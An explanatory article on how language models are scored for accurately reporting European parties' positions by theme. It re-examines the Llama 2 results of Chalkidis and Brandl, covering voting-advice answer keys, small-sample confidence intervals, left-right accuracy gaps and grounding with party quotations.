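# How accurately language models report party positions on liberal values, the environment, the economy and immigration

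## What a theme-by-theme accuracy score measures

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. People ask these models where parties stand on issues such as taxes, climate policy or asylum. To check the answers, researchers take a list of policy statements for which someone has already recorded every party's position, ask the model for each party's position on them, and count how often its answers match the record. Grouping the statements by policy area gives a separate score for each area, such as the environment or immigration.

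*Llama meets EU* (Chalkidis and Brandl, 2024) includes the best-known table of accuracy scores by theme. Scores for Meta's open model Llama 2 Chat ranged from 53% on the environment to 81% on immigration. The meaning of these percentages depends on several small decisions, which are easiest to follow with a single question.

### From one question to a percentage

Chalkidis and Brandl asked the model whether the German party Die Grünen (the Greens) would agree that "the state should provide stronger financial support to unemployed workers". The prompt gave the country, the party's name, the statement and five options, from (a), complete disagreement, to (e), complete agreement, with (c) as neutral. It included nothing from the party's programme, so the model had to rely on its training. The model chose (d), "tend to agree", and added a few sentences about the party's concern for social justice.

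The score counts only the letter the model chooses, which can contradict the model's explanation. Elsewhere in the same study, versions of the model trained further on parliamentary speeches sometimes chose one side and then argued for the other.

The next step reduces the five options to agreement or disagreement, both for the model's answer and for the party's documented position. "Tend to agree" and "completely agree" both count as agreement, and the two forms of disagreement merge in the same way. If Die Grünen agree with the statement at all, option (d) is correct, even if it misjudges how strongly they agree.

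Judging by the published percentages, the score leaves out statements on which a party takes no side, because there is no correct side for the model to report. The model's score for PASOK, the Greek social democratic party, is 64.3%, or nine correct out of 14, although the questionnaire has 22 statements. A total of 14 also fits the result when the researchers gave the model a quotation from the party instead of its name, so the number of scored statements seems to depend on the party's record and not on the model's replies.

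What remains is a simple fraction:

position accuracy = party positions the model reports correctly ÷ party positions scored × 100

By this formula a reply of "neutral" is an error, since it matches neither side.

A theme score is the average of these percentages across parties. On immigration, the five German parties in the study scored 50, 100, 100, 100 and 50, which gives Germany 80. Each party has the same weight, no matter how many of its positions were left after the neutral ones were removed. SYRIZA, a Greek left-wing party, had no position to score on the environment, so it is left out of that average. Chalkidis and Brandl also ran their questions under three different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) and averaged the results, in case the wording of the instructions affected the answers.

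### Where the answer key comes from

The documented positions form the answer key. Researchers usually borrow it from a voting advice application, so nearly all the work of making it is done before anyone thinks of testing a language model. These applications are online questionnaires in which voters respond to a few dozen statements and get a list of parties ranked by how closely the parties' positions match their answers.

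EU&I is an application of this type for European Parliament elections. According to its *Calculating the nearest political party*, the program turns each answer into a number, from 0 for complete disagreement to 100 for complete agreement in steps of 25, and adds up the differences between voter and party. A voter at 75 and a party at 0 are 75 points apart on that statement, and the gap counts double if the voter marks the issue as important. A test of a language model needs only the parties' answers.

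The European University Institute, a research university in Florence, has run the project since 2009. Chalkidis and Brandl took their answer key from the 2019 edition, which covered 22 statements and 272 parties in 28 countries, according to euandi2019. The 2024 edition had 30 statements and 284 parties. Its 152 coders had to support every position with a snippet of text from party documents or the media, according to the European University Institute's *Research helping citizens and citizens helping research* (2025).

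*Longitudinal dataset of political issue-positions of 411 parties across 28 European countries* (Reiljan, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes how the project determines each party's positions. The project invites each party to place itself on the statements. Separately, at least two experts from the country place the same party using a ranked list of sources, starting with the party's manifesto for the European election and continuing to interviews and older documents. The team then compares the two placements and asks the party for more evidence where they differ, and the experts decide if the disagreement persists.

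Many parties never reply. In 2019 all 15 German parties co-operated, but only one of 12 did in France and one of 12 in Greece. The Llama 2 study covers only these three countries, so about two thirds of its answer key rests almost entirely on expert judgement. Some of the model's apparent errors about French or Greek parties could therefore be disagreements with a coder's reading of a manifesto.

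On the five-point scale, coders record complete agreement when a party stresses its position and expresses no doubts, and "tend to agree" when it hedges, gives the matter little emphasis or addresses only part of the statement. Choosing between them is a judgement about tone, which is a decent reason to score only which side the party takes. Reiljan and colleagues also distinguish "neutral", an argued position with a source behind it, from "no opinion", which coders use when they can find no information. A deliberately neutral party therefore has a real position, but a two-sided score doesn't test whether the model knows it.

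Wahl-O-Mat, the official German application, works differently. The Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) has offered it since 2002, and voters used it 26 million times before the federal election of February 2025, as bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025) reports. It has 38 statements, and the possible positions are agree, disagree and neutral. bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 geht online* (2025) states that the answers and the reasons for them come only from the parties themselves. But political scientists check the replies to 80 to 100 draft statements and ask a party to revise its answer where they find a discrepancy, according to *In use millions of times*, a page by 3pc, the agency that designed the tool.

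The Wahl-O-Mat key records what a party chooses to tell voters shortly before an election, while the EU and I key records what outside readers conclude from the party's documents, with the party's help if it offers any. A model that learned about parties mostly from news coverage might match one key better than the other, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

Both projects also look for statements that divide the parties and drop those on which all parties agree. The resulting score therefore measures accuracy on contested questions, and does not show how accurately a model reports the many policies that parties share.

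### How statements become themes

Someone has to decide which statements belong to themes such as "the environment" or "immigration". In EU and I, every statement has a value for every theme: plus one if agreeing with it moves a party up on that theme, minus one if agreeing moves the party down, and zero if the statement is irrelevant. Chalkidis and Brandl use seven themes scored this way, four of which matter most for comparing a model's knowledge across policy areas.

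| Theme | One of its statements | What agreement indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal society | Legalising same-sex marriage is a good thing | More personal freedom |
| Environment | Renewable energy deserves support even if energy costs rise | More environmental protection |
| Economic liberalisation | Government spending should fall so that taxes can fall | A smaller role for the state |
| Immigration | Immigrants from outside Europe should have to accept "our culture and values" | More restriction |

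The word "liberal" has two unrelated meanings here. Liberal society covers personal freedoms, such as same-sex marriage, euthanasia and the use of soft drugs, while economic liberalisation covers lower taxes and less state spending. Many green and left-wing parties support the first and oppose the second, so a model that treated "liberal" as a single position would misreport their views on one theme or the other. Political scientists routinely measure the two separately. The European University Institute's *InDivEU* (2020), a codebook for a dataset of party positions, has one scale for the role that parties want government to play in the economy and another for their views on personal freedom, tradition and order.

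A statement can belong to several themes at once. The one on renewable energy counts as a plus for the environment and a minus for economic liberalisation. Another, on making immigration more restrictive, counts towards immigration, liberal society, and law and order. The signs matter when researchers plot where a party stands, but they don't affect accuracy, since a reply is right or wrong regardless of the sign. Because themes overlap, a single mistake about a party's position on restricting immigration lowers three of a model's theme scores.

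The themes also differ in size. In the Llama 2 study, liberal society has seven statements, while the environment and immigration have two each. On a two-statement theme, a single party can score only 0, 50 or 100, or have no score.

Trechsel, Garzia and Cicchi sort the same 22 statements differently in their record of the 2019 dataset, putting each statement in just one of nine topics. One of the three statements in their migration topic is about distributing asylum seekers among member states. Chalkidis and Brandl count that statement under liberal society and European integration instead. Moving it to immigration would change the model's immigration score even if its answers stayed the same.

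### The party families

National parties with similar politics sit together in groups in the European Parliament, and researchers often report accuracy by group. The group names below are from the parliament elected in 2019.

- The European People's Party (EPP) is the centre-right group, with Germany's CDU, France's Les Républicains and Greece's New Democracy.
- The Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D) is the social-democratic group, home to Germany's SPD, the French Socialist Party and PASOK.
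- The Greens–European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA) brings together green parties of the left, among them Die Grünen and the French party EELV.
- The European United Left (GUE/NGL) stands further left and includes Die Linke in Germany, La France Insoumise and SYRIZA.
- Identity and Democracy (ID) is the far-right group of Germany's AfD and France's National Rally, and Chalkidis and Brandl's average for it also takes in Golden Dawn, a Greek far-right party.

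The Greek Communist Party belongs to no group in the European Parliament, and Chalkidis and Brandl treat it as a left-wing party opposed to the EU. Their test of party knowledge includes no party from the parliament's liberal group, which limits its use for judging how well a model reports positions on liberal values.

### Knowledge, own stance and treatment

Position accuracy measures a model's knowledge of party positions. Errors can be lopsided, since a model might misreport right-wing parties more often than left-wing ones, and readers often treat accuracy as a measure of political bias. But people also use "political bias" to mean a model's leaning when nobody has named a party, or unequal treatment of its users, and each of these needs its own test.

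Researchers can measure a model's own stance by giving it the same questionnaire without asking it to answer for a party. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) put 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements to six commercial models and compared their replies with those of the German parties. ChatGPT-4o agreed with the Greens at a rate of 73.5% and with the AfD at 36.7%. These figures resemble accuracy scores because both are percentages per party from a voting advice application, but they measure agreement. The low AfD figure shows that the model, when asked for its own answer, seldom took the AfD's side. It is not evidence that the model misreports the AfD's positions.

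To test whether a model treats users differently depending on who they are, Batzner and colleagues also opened some prompts with the user introducing himself as Friedrich Merz, who then led the CDU-CSU in the German parliament. With that opening, the older ChatGPT-3.5's agreement with the CDU-CSU rose by 8.7 percentage points, while its agreement with the social democrats, the Greens and the Left fell. Telling the model "You are Friedrich Merz" moved the answers in much the same way, and the team concluded that "personalization" described the change better than flattery.

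Models can also treat parties unequally in tasks that don't ask for an opinion. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon compared how well models translate speeches from the European Parliament. The models translated speeches by the majority parties of left and right better than speeches by outsider parties. A policy questionnaire would not have detected this gap, which does not follow the left-right divide.

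A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Llama 2 Chat correctly reported both of the National Rally's scored positions on immigration. But in an article by the University of Copenhagen (2024), Chalkidis describes the model's own answers as closer to the Greens and the social democrats than to the centre right or the far right. This lean appeared only after the researchers loosened the model's standing instructions. Under the original instructions, it called itself neutral or declined to answer, so an ordinary user asking for its opinion would probably have seen no lean.

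A model could also decline every request for its own view and still tell a voter that a party wants higher taxes when the party has promised to cut them.

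## Reading the best-known table and testing its gaps

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Chalkidis and Brandl published their test of its 13-billion-parameter chat version in June 2024. Newer models do much better. *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024) reports an accuracy of 64% for Llama 2, against 82% on the 2024 EU and I questionnaire for Mixtral, an open model from December 2023. The theme scores for Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to what a chatbot gets wrong today. They are still worth examining because any theme-by-theme table built from a voting advice application can have the same weak points.

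### The published scores

The scores below come from the version of the test whose prompt gave only a party's name and country. The last column is the unweighted average across the 15 parties in the detailed results.

| Theme | Statements | Published score (%) | Average of the 15 printed parties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 2 | 81.2 | 80.0 |
| Law and order | 7 | 77.3 | 75.7 |
| Liberal society | 7 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
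| Financial restrictions | 6 | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Economic liberalisation | 8 | 69.4 | 69.0 |
| European integration | 8 | 65.1 | 60.9 |
| Environment | 2 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

The statement counts follow from the scores themselves. In another part of the study, the model had to pick the party behind a quotation, and all 22 statements counted for every party. Every law-and-order score in that part is a multiple of one seventh, so the theme has seven statements. (The paper's own list appears to mark fewer statements for law and order and for the economy, so the list and the scores may not match exactly.)

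The seven counts add up to 40, but the questionnaire has only 22 statements, so the average statement is counted almost twice. Both environmental statements, for example, also count as economic ones. Eight of the 15 parties have the same score on liberal society as on law and order, because the two themes share so many statements. Reiljan and colleagues found that the questionnaire's statements mostly fall along three dimensions: economic left and right, cultural liberalism and conservatism, and support for or opposition to the EU. The seven theme scores therefore contain much less independent information about the model than seven separate findings would.

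The published scores also differ from the averages of the parties in the table. On the environment, the scores of the 14 parties that have one add up to 700, an average of 50.0. The published score is 53.3, which would be the average if a fifteenth party had scored 100. The differences are small and change the order of the themes only by swapping liberal society and financial restrictions.

Here are those rows, with the left-wing parties at the top.

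| Party | Liberal society | Environment | EU | Economy | Finance | Immigration | Law and order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD (Germany) | 66.7 | 100 | 71.4 | 87.5 | 80 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Die Grünen (Germany) | 80 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| Die Linke (Germany) | 100 | 50 | 57.1 | 75 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Socialist Party (France) | 83.3 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83.3 |
| EELV (France) | 85.7 | 100 | 50 | 75 | 83.3 | 100 | 71.4 |
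| La France Insoumise (France) | 71.4 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 71.4 |
| SYRIZA (Greece) | 66.7 | none | 50 | 80 | 83.3 | 100 | 60 |
| PASOK (Greece) | 20 | 100 | 33.3 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Communist Party, KKE (Greece) | 80 | 0 | 83.3 | 71.4 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 |
| CDU (Germany) | 57.1 | 0 | 62.5 | 25 | 33.3 | 50 | 71.4 |
| Les Républicains (France) | 57.1 | 0 | 42.9 | 28.6 | 20 | 50 | 71.4 |
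| New Democracy (Greece) | 60 | 0 | 33.3 | 60 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| AfD (Germany) | 83.3 | 0 | 75 | 42.9 | 60 | 50 | 83.3 |
| National Rally (France) | 85.7 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 85.7 |
| Golden Dawn (Greece) | 71.4 | 0 | 62.5 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 71.4 |

PASOK's 20 on liberal society stands out because no other party scored below 57 on that theme. The five Greek scores on the theme average 59.6, but Chalkidis and Brandl report an average of 67.6. PASOK scored 60 when the prompt quoted the party without naming it, and replacing the 20 with 60 raises the Greek average to exactly 67.6. The same substitution makes the Greek averages for European integration, law and order, and all statements together match the published ones.

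The most likely explanation is that a row from the wrong test was used in the averages. If so, the 20 may well be PASOK's real score, because the study's separate average for social-democratic parties (73.3) can be reproduced only with the overall figure printed in PASOK's row. Every published overall score can also be reproduced by using the substituted row and adding one party that the table omits. The paper mentions neither the substitution nor a sixteenth party, so this explanation is an inference from the arithmetic.

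### How much two statements can show

The most striking result in the table, the gap between immigration and the environment, is based on four statements. If both environmental statements counted for all 14 parties with a score, the model answered 28 questions on the environment and got 14 right. On immigration, it answered at most 30 and got 24 right.

A small sample can produce a high or low score by luck. The usual way to show how much is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that 95 out of 100 such ranges would contain the true accuracy. The textbook formula works badly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the model's true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.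 If a model gets everything right, the textbook interval shrinks to nothing, as if there were no doubt left. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which kept close to its promised 95% with few questions. For a share p of correct answers out of n, it runs between these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the environment, p is 0.5 and n is 28. The interval is centered on 0.5 and extends 1.96 × √(0.00893 + 0.00123) ÷ 1.137, or 0.174, in each direction, so it runs from 32.6% to 67.4%. The same calculation for immigration, where p is 0.8 and n is 30, gives 62.7% to 90.5%.

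Two intervals can overlap slightly, as these do, even when the difference between the scores is too large to be explained by chance. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about 5 to 50 points, which excludes zero. If the 58 answers were independent of each other, a reader could fairly conclude that Llama 2 did better on immigration, though the size of the difference would be very uncertain.

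The smaller gaps in the table fail even this lenient test. Llama 2 scored five points higher on liberal society than on economic liberalisation, but with at most 105 answers on one theme and 120 on the other, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. We therefore can't tell from these data which theme it reported more accurately.

The assumption that the answers are independent is also wrong, and without it the case for a real gap between immigration and the environment fails. The 28 environmental answers concern only two statements, each repeated for up to 14 parties. If the model misunderstood "green taxes", or tended to give one particular answer to the statement about them, that would affect its answers for many parties. Adding more parties would not solve this, because the answers would still concern the same two statements.

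Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for questions that come in groups. It takes the ordinary standard error (a measure of how far a score is likely to be off by chance) and adds a term for how much the answers within a group go right or wrong together. The correction changes nothing if those answers are unrelated, and it treats each group as a single observation if they always go right or wrong together. On a test that asks 250 school mathematics problems in several languages, 2,500 questions in all, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. That test closely resembles asking about one policy statement for many parties, except that it has 250 groups and the environment theme has two. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

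If all the answers to a statement were right or wrong together, the environment score would rest on two observations, and its Wilson interval would run from about 9% to 91%. The immigration interval would run from about 22% to 98%. The correct widths are somewhere between these extremes and the narrower intervals above, but the published table can't be used to work them out because it has no results for individual statements. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that calculates such intervals automatically, but it would not help here because it needs a table with the result for every question.

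Having those results would help only a little. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Miller's correction also produced intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. The only method that worked well for grouped questions was a Bayesian model that estimates how much the groups differ, and two groups provide very little information about that.

Running each question under three system prompts doesn't enlarge the sample either. Three answers about the CDU and green taxes still answer one question, and Miller warns against counting repeated answers as separate ones.

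On the environment, too, the model's answers about the same party tended to be right or wrong together. Twelve of the 14 parties scored either 0 or 100, and only Die Linke and the National Rally scored 50. If each party had two unrelated answers, each with an even chance of being right, about half the parties would score 50. Some of the extreme scores may come from parties with only one scored statement, which can't score 50, but this probably doesn't explain all of them. Applying Miller's correction by party, with all 28 answers counted, raises the standard error from 9.4 to 12.4 points. More importantly, the increase suggests that the model's accuracy on the environment depended heavily on which party the question was about.

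So Llama 2 did worse on these two environmental statements than on these two immigration statements, but two statements are too few to show whether it knew less about parties' environmental policies in general. Judging that would take far more statements on each theme.

### Left-wing and right-wing parties

Grouping the parties into left and right shows a pattern that does not appear in the theme averages. The left-right accuracy gap on a theme is the average score for left-wing parties minus the average for right-wing parties. The left-wing parties are the three German, three French and two Greek parties at the top of the table, and the right-wing parties are the six at the bottom. The calculation leaves out the Greek Communists because they are an anti-EU party outside the parliament's groups.

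On the environment, SYRIZA has no score, which leaves seven left-wing parties:

left: (100 + 100 + 50 + 100 + 100 + 100 + 100) ÷ 7 = 92.9

right: (0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 50 + 0) ÷ 6 = 8.3

The model got no environmental position right for five of the six right-wing parties. The results for the other themes are below, with the gaps calculated before rounding.

| Theme | Left (%) | Right (%) | Gap (points) |
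|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 93 | 8 | +85 |
| Economic liberalisation | 90 | 41 | +49 |
| Financial restrictions | 91 | 44 | +47 |
| Immigration | 88 | 67 | +21 |
| Liberal society | 72 | 69 | +3 |
| European integration | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| Law and order | 72 | 77 | −6 |

The environment is the model's worst theme overall, but its best of the seven for left-wing parties. The published figure of 53% averages near-perfect answers about those parties with almost entirely wrong answers about the others, so it depends on how many of each the researchers included. A sample with more green parties would have made the environment look like one of the model's strengths.

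To test whether the 85-point gap could be luck, we can ignore the political labels and divide the same 13 parties at random into groups of seven and six. Only two of the 1,716 possible divisions give the group of seven as large a lead as the left has. The economic gap is even harder to attribute to chance. All eight left-wing parties scored 75 or more and all six right-wing parties scored 60 or less, a separation that occurs in only one of 3,003 possible divisions. The scores on financial restrictions are just as completely separated. On immigration, about 16% of random divisions produce a lead at least as large as the left's, so that gap may well be due to chance.

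This is stronger evidence than the comparison between themes, because it compares parties on the same statements. The difficulty of a statement can't explain why the model gets it right for one side and wrong for the other. But the environmental gap still comes from two statements, both about whether a party accepts a cost (higher taxes or more expensive energy) for an environmental benefit. The model's errors might not split the same way on a statement about protecting forests or banning pesticides.

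The overlap between themes inflates the economic gap. Both environmental statements also count as economic, and nearly all the model's answers on them were wrong for the right-wing parties. Scores without these statements can be reconstructed from the percentages. For example, the CDU's 25% on the economy means two correct answers out of eight. Both environmental answers were wrong, so the model got two of the other six right, or 33%. For some parties it is unclear whether one or both environmental statements counted, so the right's adjusted average is a range. Without those statements, it rises from 41% to between 49% and 58%, while the left's stays at 89%. The gap shrinks from 49 points to between 31 and 41. That is still large, but a good part of the original gap came from counting the environmental errors again under the economy.

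On liberal society, the size of the left's lead depends on PASOK's doubtful score of 20. With that score, the left averages 72% and leads by 3 points. If PASOK had scored 60, the left would average 77% and lead by 8 points, and without PASOK it would average 79% and lead by 10. Including the Greek Communists makes little difference on liberal society, but on the environment, where they scored 0, it would lower the left's average to 81%.

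Treating the right as one bloc also hides a difference between far-right and centre-right parties. On liberal society, the three far-right parties average 80% and the three centre-right parties 58%, with the left in between. On immigration, the far right averages 83%, close to the left's 88%, while the centre right averages 50%. On these two themes, Llama 2 had difficulty with the centre-right CDU, Les Républicains and New Democracy rather than with right-wing positions in general. On the environment and the economy, it did badly on both kinds of right-wing party.

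This comparison covers only three parties of each kind, but Chalkidis found something similar with Mixtral on the 2024 questionnaire, which kept some of the 2019 statements and added others. Mixtral correctly reported 69% of the CDU's positions, 83% of the SPD's, 86% of the AfD's and 96% of Die Grünen's, the highest among the German parties. Chalkidis argues that parties with a distinct political profile are easier to report. That seems plausible for immigration, where a model could report the positions of the far right and the Greens correctly from reputation alone but would need to know more about a party between them. Chalkidis gives results by party and political group but not by theme, so they don't show whether the newer model still has the environmental gap.

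Not every system is more accurate about left-wing parties. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools (2025)* tested Wahl.Chat, an online tool that German voters could question about party positions before the 2025 election. The researchers entered the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for five parties, once with a neutral option and once asking only for agreement or disagreement. About a quarter of the answers differed from the parties' own Wahl-O-Mat answers. The share was highest for the Greens (32%) and lowest for the AfD (21%), the reverse of what Llama 2's results would suggest. In many of these cases, only the tool or only the party gave a neutral answer. A two-sided score handles such cases differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Llama 2's, but they are a good reason not to assume that every system built on a language model shares Llama 2's pattern.

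### What a fixed answer would score

Llama 2's accuracies of 93% on one side and 8% on the other look much more like the results of giving the same answer every time than of guessing. Random guessing would also average about 50% overall, but it would score about 50% on each side.

The constant-answer baseline is the score a model would get by giving the same reply to every statement. If that reply is "agree", the model's score for each party is the share of statements the party agrees with. On the two environmental statements, the model would score 100 for a party that agrees with both, 50 for a party that agrees with one and rejects the other, and 0 for a party that rejects both. The scores would look like complete knowledge of some parties and none of others, even though the model's replies didn't depend on which party was named.

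Voting advice applications make this problem worse than in an ordinary quiz, because their makers choose statements that divide the parties. If half the parties agree with a statement, a fixed answer is right for half of them. The score for a fixed answer also depends on the mix of parties. This sample, again without the Greek Communists, has eight parties on the left and six on the right. If a theme split the two sides perfectly, a model that always gave the left's answer would score 57%. Llama 2's 69% on the economy should be compared with a figure like that, not with zero.

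The averages for the two sides are enough for a simple check of whether Llama 2 told the parties apart. If two parties take opposite positions on a statement, a model that gives the same answer for both is right about exactly one of them, so their scores average 50. The same holds for two groups of parties with opposite positions. On the environment, the left's 92.9 and the right's 8.3 average 50.6, almost exactly what giving the same answer for every party would produce. The average is 65 on the economy and 77 on immigration. If the two sides hold opposing positions on these themes, Llama 2 told the parties apart quite well on immigration, somewhat on the economy and hardly at all on the environment.

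The gaps may also partly reflect how the statements are worded. Agreeing with either environmental statement means supporting a green policy. Agreeing with any of the economic statements that Chalkidis and Brandl list, except the one on cutting spending to lower taxes, means favouring a larger role for the state or higher taxes. A model that tends to agree would therefore often be correct about the left and mistaken about the right on both themes, which are among those with the widest gaps. The statements on liberal society are nearly balanced, with agreement being the liberal answer to four, including those on same-sex marriage and euthanasia, and the conservative answer to three, such as tougher punishment for criminals. A tendency to agree would mostly cancel out there, which fits the small gap on that theme.

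The immigration scores show that Llama 2 cannot have been answering "agree" to everything. Agreeing with either immigration statement means wanting more restriction, so a habit of agreeing should have made the model more accurate on right-wing parties, yet it was more accurate on left-wing ones. It also scored 100 for both Die Grünen and the National Rally, which it could not have done by always giving the same answer unless the two parties took the same side on immigration. At most, it answered "agree" automatically on some themes or for some statements.

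The model may instead have assumed that left-wing parties support green policies and right-wing parties oppose them, which would produce much the same scores on the environment. If the CDU and the others were on record as supporting these two policies, that stereotype would be wrong for them every time. It would make conservative parties look less green than they are, whereas a habit of agreeing would make them look greener. The model could also have answered "neutral" for the right-wing parties, which counts as an error. An accuracy score can't separate these cases because it doesn't show which wrong answer the model gave.

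The parties' recorded positions would help to decide between them. *euandi 2019 dataset* (Trechsel, Garzia and Cicchi, 2019) includes those positions for every party. It would take a few minutes to look up the 14 parties' positions on the two environmental statements, drop any neutral ones, and work out what "agree" would score for each party. If the model always agreed, the SPD, Die Grünen, the French Socialists, EELV, La France Insoumise and PASOK should be recorded as agreeing with every scored statement. Die Linke and the National Rally should agree with one and reject the other. The CDU, the AfD, Les Républicains, New Democracy, Golden Dawn and the Greek Communists should agree with neither. If even one party did not fit this pattern, the model did not always agree, though it might still have done so for most of the others.

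Chalkidis and Brandl don't report this comparison. The calculations above use their published scores, not the parties' recorded positions, so they don't test whether Llama 2 gave a fixed answer on the environment. Even a perfect match would not quite prove that it did, since the model could in principle reach "agree" separately for each party. Proving it would require the model's actual replies.

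The printed results contain one indirect sign that the model was giving a fixed answer on the environment rather than relying on a stereotype about right-wing parties. When the prompt gave the model a quotation from the party instead of its name, the environmental score stayed exactly the same for all 14 parties, as it would with a fixed answer. A stereotype should have had less effect without the name, although the model could sometimes have guessed the party from the quotation.

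## Finding out why a theme scores low

A theme score shows how often a model misreports party positions, but not why. A low score could have at least five causes, and they need different remedies. Putting a party's programme in the prompt helps if the model never learned the party's position, but not if it answers "agree" to everything. If the answer key is wrong, the model may not need fixing.

| Possible cause | Observation that sets it apart |
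|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | Accuracy jumps when the prompt includes the party's position, and the errors fall mainly on small parties, new parties and recent decisions |
| It infers the position from the party's general reputation | The errors occur where a party departs from its image, and the answer can change when "Party A" replaces the name above the same text |
| It leans towards "agree" | The model also agrees with the opposite of the statement |
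| The party's line is hard to predict | Well-informed people make similar mistakes when they answer from memory |
| The answer key is debatable | Careful readers who have the party's text disagree with the key, or with each other |

The causes can also combine. A model that lacks a fact still has to choose an option, and it may base its choice on the party's reputation or repeat an answer it often gives.

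Researchers can quickly narrow down why a theme scores low by putting the relevant facts or source text into the prompt, which they call grounding, and asking the question again. If accuracy rises sharply, the model had been missing the party's position, whatever it used in its place. If accuracy barely changes, either the model isn't using the text or the text doesn't support the answer key.

### Giving Llama 2 the party's own words

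Chalkidis and Brandl ran their questions again, replacing the parties' names with the quotations from EU and I's answer key. Each prompt presented a quotation as something "someone said" and asked whether that person would agree with the statement.

| Theme | Name only (%) | Quotation only (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| European integration | 65.1 | 76.0 | +10.9 |
| Financial restrictions | 70.4 | 78.1 | +7.7 |
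| Economic liberalisation | 69.4 | 73.1 | +3.7 |
| Liberal society | 74.3 | 76.8 | +2.5 |
| Environment | 53.3 | 53.3 | 0 |
| Law and order | 77.3 | 75.9 | −1.4 |
| Immigration | 81.2 | 78.1 | −3.1 |

The gain on European integration suggests that the model lacked knowledge. The three largest increases were all for Greek parties: PASOK went from 33% to 100%, SYRIZA from 50% to 100% and New Democracy from 33% to 67%. Llama 2 is an English-language model, and it plausibly learned less about Greek parties' views on the EU than about German parties' views. The scores printed for the individual parties, which avoid the apparent mix-up over PASOK, give a larger gain, from 61% to 75%.

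The drop on immigration is a net loss of one correct answer. Die Grünen and the French Socialists each lost one of their two correct answers, and La France Insoumise gained one.

Adding quotations from the parties to the prompt did not change the environmental scores for any party. If the quotations state the parties' positions, missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation for the low scores. Llama 2 got the statements on green taxes and renewable energy wrong for the CDU, even though the prompt included the party's own words on both subjects.

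The evidence against reputation as the explanation is weaker, because Llama 2 could often identify the party behind a quotation. It picked the right party from a list of five for 47% of the quotations, while guessing would get 20%. But it attributed neither of the CDU's environmental quotations to the CDU, so the CDU's reputation can't easily explain those two errors. The model could have mistaken the quotations for the AfD's, in which case the AfD's reputation might explain them.

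The remaining explanations are that the model answers out of habit, the answer key is unreliable, or the model is too weak to apply the quotation to the statement. Someone could check the key by reading the quotations, at most 28 of them, to see whether they support the recorded positions. Rewording the two statements so that agreement means less environmental protection would show whether the model is answering out of habit.

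The quotations did little to improve accuracy on right-wing parties' economic positions either. With quotations, Llama 2 scored 95% on economic liberalisation for left-wing parties and 44% for right-wing ones, a gap of 51 points, compared with 49 without them. The model's errors on right-wing economic positions therefore did not come mainly from a lack of information about what those parties had said.

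On liberal society, the average score changed little, but some parties' scores changed a lot, in both directions. The CDU rose from 57% to 100%, while the National Rally fell from 86% to 57% and Golden Dawn from 71% to 43%. Answering from a party's reputation often works, and for those two far-right parties the name was a better guide than the quotation. Many of the quotations were machine-translated, which may also have lowered scores.

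### Are some parties simply harder?

Chalkidis and Brandl suspected that some parties' positions are harder to predict, for people as well as models. To check, they assigned positions to the German parties themselves and compared the results with the answer key. On average, they matched it 75% of the time for the CDU and 90% for Die Grünen. Llama 2 had scored 50% for the CDU and 90% for Die Grünen from the names, and 55% and 90% from the quotations.

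So the model did as well as the researchers on Die Grünen but fell 20 to 25 points short on the CDU. Very roughly, half of its error on the CDU is of a size that people make too, and the other half needs a different explanation. (The people and the model need not have missed the same statements.)

This check is hard to interpret further because the paper does not specify whether the researchers worked from the quotations or from general knowledge. If they relied on general knowledge, their mistakes suggest that the CDU's line is hard to predict. If they had just read the quotations, which are the evidence behind the answer key, their mistakes suggest that the key is debatable.

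Chalkidis and Brandl's own explanation is that the EPP, the CDU's group in the European Parliament, is a "big tent" whose members hold many different views. They support this partly with another experiment, in which they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on each political group's speeches. The EPP copy matched its group's positions poorly even though it had the most speeches, about 25,000, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the failure. But a wide range of views can't be the only reason either, because they also call the social democrats a big tent, and those parties reached 86% in the quotation test.

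### What better models do with the text

Chalkidis repeated the grounding test on the 2024 questionnaire with Mixtral and a smaller model from the same company, Mistral 7B. This version is a cleaner test because it kept the party's name in the prompt and only added the quotation. Mixtral rose from 82% to 91% and Mistral 7B from 76% to 91%. The quotation closed the six-point gap between them, so the larger model's advantage came mostly from what it had learned about the parties in training.

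The CDU's score went from 69% to 100%. Llama 2 had gained only about five points on the CDU from the same kind of evidence, although on a different questionnaire and without the name. The increase to 100% supports the modest claim that centre-right positions are hard to guess, but weakens the idea that they are hard to report even for a model that can read them. Italy's Partito Democratico stayed at 85.7% whether Mixtral had a quotation, search results or nothing, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for errors like those.

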